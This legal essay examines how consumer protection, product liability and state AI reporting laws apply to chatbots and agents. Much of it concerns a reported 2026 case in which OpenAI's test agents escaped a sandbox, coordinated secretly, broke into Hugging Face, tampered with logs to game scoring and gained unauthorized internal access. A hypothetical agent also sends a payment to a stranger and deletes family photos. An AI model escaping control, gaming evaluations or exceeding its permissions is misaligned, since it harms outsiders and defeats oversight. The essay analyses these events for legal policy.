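The CPSC, the regulator that handled Gree's dehumidifiers, can deal with dangerous software in a physical product. In 2023 Future Motion recalled about 300,000 Onewheel electric skateboards after reports of four deaths. The boards could stop balancing when riders pushed them past their limits. For most models, the remedy was a software update that warned the rider with a buzz. A talking toy that ran on GPT-4o would also be a consumer product, because the toy is a physical object.

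ChatGPT on its own is a much weaker case. People use it for personal purposes, but the Consumer Product Safety Act covers only an "article", which ordinarily means a physical thing. The Tenth Circuit's narrow reading of the Act in the Tulsa ride case would be another obstacle. The CPSC would also have to show a risk of death, injury or serious illness, and a flattering answer creates that risk only through what the user then does.

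If a court accepted a chatbot as a consumer product, its provider would have the same reporting and recall duties as Gree. A separate provision requires a manufacturer to report when at least three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same product model end in settlements or judgments for the claimants within a fixed two-year period. Character Technologies agreed to settle five cases in January 2026. If three of them met these criteria, it would have had to report them to the CPSC, even if the settlements were confidential.

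As the Act stands, though, the CPSC probably could not have required any of the four missing steps in April 2025. Congress could change that by adding software to the Act's definition of "consumer product". The agency would then need staff who can test language models, which takes different skills from testing appliances such as dehumidifiers.

### Late suits and silent companies

Critics of using consumer protection law this way can point to the delay. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (Iowa Attorney General, 2025) describes a December 2025 letter in which a bipartisan group of attorneys general demanded stronger safeguards from OpenAI and other companies. *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a coalition was investigating OpenAI by June 2026 and that the company said it was cooperating. The eight suits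 followed in October, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

In a statement that Carolino quotes, Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach argues that states can "move quickly" while Congress deliberates. Ten months from a letter to a lawsuit may be quick compared with Congress but is very slow compared with a software release, and the trials and appeals are still to come.

A second objection is that deception depends on what the company claimed. Two companies could sell equally dangerous chatbots, but only the one that had promised safety would have deceived its users. Some of the evidence against OpenAI is safety commitments that it announced and allegedly did not keep. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to announce fewer commitments, which would leave the public knowing less.

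Much of this objection does not apply to the ban on unfair practices, because a company can violate it without making any claims about its product. The FTC acted against Rite Aid even though the company had told shoppers nothing about its system's accuracy. Arizona's claims about addictive design and unlicensed advice also do not depend on advertising. The ban's broad wording lets states act against conduct that no product rule anticipated, such as a chatbot that imitates affection to keep a teenager talking. Legislators could hardly have described that practice in advance, and a list of banned features would soon be out of date.

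These laws are so broad that a company can't easily tell which design a jury will later consider unfair, and judges in different states could order different changes to a model that OpenAI runs centrally. That uncertainty seems worth accepting when a danger is known and continuing, since the alternative in most states is to leave each injured family to sue. When a fault is new, the larger weakness is that these laws generally don't require a company to disclose what it has found. The attorneys general have had to rely on chat logs, whistleblowers and OpenAI's own announcements.

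Idaho's suit comes closest to filling that gap. It asks the court to make OpenAI report incidents in which autonomous systems escape their controls or gain access to resources without authorization. The order would bind only OpenAI, and it would not require the company to report a case in which a chatbot flattered a user into giving up medication.

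## AI agents that harm people who bought nothing: the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, some AI agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unsanctioned message board between July 7 and July 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI said the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

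OpenAI was both the maker and the only user of these agents. Hugging Face had no part in the test and, unlike a road worker who can see a robotaxi coming, had no way of knowing about it.

### Nothing sold and nothing released

Most of the product duties in earlier sections never applied. The Consumer Product Safety Act covers only articles distributed in commerce, and OpenAI had distributed nothing. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation covers only products supplied to others. The EU's AI Act largely exempts testing before release, though its incident duties might cover a model already on the EU market.

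US strict liability has the same limit. At least one of the models was unreleased, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on all of them for the test, according to a company statement that Common Dreams quotes. The nearest precedent is the Texas case about a tire that failed during its maker's own test. The maker was not strictly liable, even though it sold other tires of the same kind. By the same reasoning, OpenAI would not be strictly liable just because its customers could use a safer version of one of the models.

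IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* points out that there are no federal requirements to report on internal models or incidents. Hugging Face, the victim, may have had a clearer duty to tell people than OpenAI did, because California requires hacked companies to disclose certain breaches of data they held. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

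California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, compared AI with ordinary products when he said that "whether it's a car or a toy", companies must not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The comparison fits cars, which need a permit for driverless tests on California's roads, better than it fits toys. A toymaker can test a dangerous toy in its own laboratory without telling a product regulator, because the toy can't hurt the public until it leaves the building, whereas an AI agent with internet access can harm people without being released.

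### California's suit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes, neither of which requires a product, a sale or a customer. California's unfair competition law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officials act to end a public nuisance, which in California is roughly a condition that harms health or interferes with the use of property for a whole community or a considerable number of people.

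The first theory resembles the one in the October suits over ChatGPT. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while breaking its own policies and going ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. It learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

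This theory protects people who might have relied on OpenAI's promises. Hugging Face was harmed by the break-in, not by relying on those promises, so the nuisance theory fits its position better. The lack of a sale may even help the state here. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because a manufacturer generally doesn't control a product after selling it. That ruling doesn't bind California courts, and even if one followed it, OpenAI could not argue that it lacked control, because it ran the agents, the computers and the test.

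OpenAI has a better argument on the scale and duration of the harm. The attack lasted about two and a half days, hit one main victim and ended in July, whereas an order to abate a nuisance is meant for a continuing problem. Bonta answers that there were other attacks, including on foreign government databases of health information, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious each event was, since a brief visit to a blocked website and an attack on a health database might each count as one.

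California's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a formal demand for information in September. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, California has so far received much less than NHTSA demanded from Waymo over school buses.

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from those he calls risky (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint's title also mentions civil penalties but not damages, and penalties would not compensate Hugging Face. An injunction could go further than a recall because a judge could set conditions for testing models OpenAI has not yet built. But it would take far longer than the California DMV's order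 against Waymo, unless the court granted temporary relief.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. Other labs have had similar incidents, which supports a rule for the whole industry but is a weak defense to a claim about what OpenAI promised and how it ran its own tests.

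Other officials have referred to AI systems as products. In a letter quoted in City & State PA (2026), a coalition of attorneys general wrote of OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products". They went on to mention consumer protection and data privacy statutes, but not product safety law.

Private claimants have a harder time using California's unfair competition law than the attorney general does, because they must have lost money or property as a result of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter the practice. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other AI developers. Under the 2023 decision, the nonprofits may qualify even though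 they bought nothing, but they could not collect civil penalties.

### Could Hugging Face claim compensation?

Hugging Face could sue for negligence without showing that OpenAI supplied a product. If Bonta's allegations are right, it would have good evidence of carelessness. Recovering its losses would be harder, because they probably consist mainly of staff time, investigators' fees and perhaps lost business. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses that had lost only income after a large gas leak near Los Angeles. Hugging Face could argue that its case is different because the agents entered its own systems, but a court would have to decide whether that was similar enough to property damage.

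Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, suggests in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) borrowing an older kind of strict liability that doesn't involve products. A company that blasts rock with dynamite generally pays for the damage however careful it was, because some danger remains even with reasonable care. Porcaro argues that testing or using advanced AI exposes digital infrastructure to a similar risk. The rule would cover internal use, and Hugging Face would not have to show a jury how a careful laboratory contains its agents.

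Porcaro accepts that this would stretch the law, since courts have traditionally applied the rule to activities that risk physical harm, not financial loss or stolen data. Another difficulty is that Bonta, in California's complaint, describes the attack as the foreseeable result of a flawed test environment and poor oversight. If better precautions would have prevented it, the activity looks more like ordinary carelessness than like blasting. Hugging Face could plead both theories, but evidence for one may weaken the other.

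Congress could create a new claim. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators from both parties to hold the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable.

### The EU rules on a maker's own use

The EU's new Product Liability Directive seems more promising because it covers software that a company makes for itself. Suppose a platform in France suffers a similar break-in in 2027.

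The agents' software is a product, and the developer is its manufacturer. But the developer is liable only if it also put the software into service in the EU. If it ran the test on servers in the United States, it could argue that it had not used the software in the EU and that only the damage happened there. The platform's users could answer that the agents were operating on French computers. The Court of Justice has not decided this question.

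The developer could also argue that a model under evaluation is unfinished, an argument that *Veedfald* left open. This defense fits a first test of a new model fairly well, but it fits much less well if the developer's staff already use the model every day to write code. The company is then using a working tool in its business, even if it plans to improve the model before selling it.

Even if the directive applies, most of the likely victims have no claim under it, because it does not cover harm to companies or the loss of data used for work.

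| Who is affected | Loss | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The French platform | Investigation costs and lost business | None, because it is a company |
| A self-employed programmer | Deleted files for a client's project | None, because the data was for work |
| A hobbyist | A deleted personal project with no backup | Possible |
| A user whose private messages the agents copied | Loss of privacy | None on that ground alone, though data protection law may help |

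In the real break-in, the agents reportedly took mostly test answers, according to Porcaro. On those facts, the directive would probably have compensated nobody. The EU's liability rules for a maker's own use of its product are therefore valuable to a person hit by a robotaxi but offer very little to a company whose servers an agent has entered.

### State laws written for developers

Three US states have passed laws that apply to companies because they develop very capable AI models, not because they sell a product. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and Arnold and Llerena note that they define it identically. The definition has four categories:

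| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorization, and this causes death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
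| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The weights in the first row are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

Only the last category could apply. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The METR and Redwood inquiry has since found that the agents tried to make the scoring system accept cheating, including by tampering with logs. That makes deception easier to prove, although a company could still argue that fooling an automated scorer is different from fooling the developer.

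According to KQED, the exception for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena disagree because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to provoke agents into deceiving the company. Their reading is closer to the text, which excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". The last requirement is the hardest to meet, since a break-in with limited financial damage is far less severe than 50 deaths.

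Jonathan Snow, an official in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so California might judge the same facts differently now. The law would still have the same kind of flaw as the car recall rules, which let Waymo decide when it has found a defect. A developer must report an incident only if it shows a greater catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

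### Deadlines, recipients and internal use

California requires the developer to send the report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York will allow 72 hours for reports, which will go to an office in its Department of Financial Services. The public does not automatically see a California report. Arnold and Llerena write that the existing laws require reports to include little more than a date and a brief summary.

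A report to California on the July break-in would have added almost nothing to what OpenAI published voluntarily, but an earlier report could have mattered much more. Mission Local reports that OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. If the law had covered events like these, California would have known about the problem two months before the agents reached Hugging Face.

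SB 53 covers companies' internal use of AI models, but mainly through risk assessments. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer arranges another schedule. The law's incident categories don't require a model to have been released, but they do require a level of harm that a break-in might not reach, since an agent could enter hundreds of companies' systems without injuring anybody. Arnold and Llerena also criticize limits on sharing what states learn about internal use, arguing that information relevant to national security is of little use "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

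None of the three laws requires a developer to get a permit before testing a model, so officials have no permit to suspend. SB 53's main sanction is a civil penalty, which the attorney general must seek in court. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to maintain a way to shut down their models and to undergo annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit may find a weak test environment without stopping the test.

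OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. No state law required either step or gave an official a say in when the training could resume.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in without requiring an injury. But it applies only to conduct that threatens outsiders, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. Agents that can gain such access may be about to escape, so a useful reporting rule should cover internal access too.

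The Office of Emergency Services has defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. The concern is reasonable, because a small office could receive thousands of trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring quick reports only for the most severe events and collecting the rest periodically. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed fuller incident reporting to government among the things California needed to secure.

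### An agent that a customer hires

Agents also harm people who have paid for them. Suppose a woman in Germany subscribes to an AI agent in January 2027 and gives it access to her bank account and online photo storage. She asks it to pay a roofer's bill of €4,000 and free up some storage space. The agent takes an account number from an old email and sends the money to a stranger. It then permanently deletes 3,000 family photographs it has wrongly identified as duplicates.

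The two mistakes have different legal consequences, even though the same agent made both on the same afternoon.

| Loss | EU product liability | Contract with the provider | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The €4,000 | Not covered, because the loss is purely financial | Her main claim against the provider | Unlikely to succeed in Germany |
| Family photographs | Covered if the agent was defective and she cannot restore them free of charge | Possible | Possible, but she would have to prove carelessness |
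| Photographs she also used for work | Not covered | Possible | Possible |

To get the money back, she should first ask the stranger to return it, since the recipient of a mistaken payment usually has to give it back. If the stranger has disappeared or spent the money, she can turn to the provider. EU consumer law requires a digital service to do what the contract promises and what a consumer can reasonably expect, but it leaves compensation for further losses to each country. In Germany, the provider would have to pay for a breach unless it could show that it was not at fault, so she would not have to prove carelessness.

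The bank's records could help her. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer if it does not. If the agent received such a warning and sent the money anyway, the provider would struggle to explain why the agent had not asked her first.

She can claim for the photographs under the directive without proving fault. She would argue that people are entitled to expect an agent to ask before it permanently destroys something. The provider might reply that she gave the agent permission to delete files, and a court could reduce her compensation if she had been careless. She may have no material loss if a backup exists, and national law decides whether she can be compensated for the sentimental value of a lost photograph.

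In the United States, she would be less certain of recovering either loss. Strict liability generally excludes purely financial loss there too, and courts have not settled whether digital files are property for this purpose. Her remaining claim would be under her contract, but providers' standard terms often limit what a customer can recover.

### Who is the user when the agent chooses its own steps?

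Her claim for the photographs assumes that the agent is a product. The European Law Institute's test of who is using the software suits a chatbot better than an agent. She chose the agent and set the task, but the agent decided which emails to read and which files to delete, and she saw the results only afterward.

A provider could argue that she had bought a service, like a customer who hires a bookkeeper and leaves the details to him. But nobody at the provider decided to delete her photographs, and the agent's choices are part of how the software works. The test is whether the customer or the company was using the software, and the company does not become the user just because the agent acts while neither is watching. If greater autonomy made software a service, providers could escape strict liability by giving customers less control.

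The answer could change if the provider promised a result and kept people involved. If a company offered to manage household bills, had staff review payments and chose its own software, it would be using the agent to perform a service. It might then be liable under the directive only as the maker of software for its own use, and that basis for liability is uncertain.

In the Hugging Face break-in, it was clear who the user was, because OpenAI had set the task and there was no customer. When a customer hires an agent, an injured outsider may have a claim against both the provider and the customer. If the woman's agent had deleted a neighbor's photographs from a shared folder, the provider could be strictly liable to the neighbor for a defect. The woman could also be liable, but only if she had been careless, for instance by giving the agent access to a folder that was not hers.

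### A refund that a chatbot promised

A Canadian tribunal has decided a case in which a company tried to disclaim responsibility for its own automated system. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after his grandmother's death when Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the airline's website, the discount was not available after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay it.

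In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt could not be expected to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

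The ruling does not bind other courts, and it was about negligence, not a defective product. But it shows that a customer can recover a purely financial loss caused by relying on information a company gave carelessly. The woman in Germany is in a different position, because her agent did not mislead her before it sent the money.

The principle can also work against her. Air Canada's chatbot spoke for Air Canada, but an agent she hires deals with outsiders on her behalf. If the agent orders the wrong roof tiles, the shop may be entitled to hold her to the order, since she gave the agent the means to place it. She could then have to pay the shop first and try to recover the money from the provider later.
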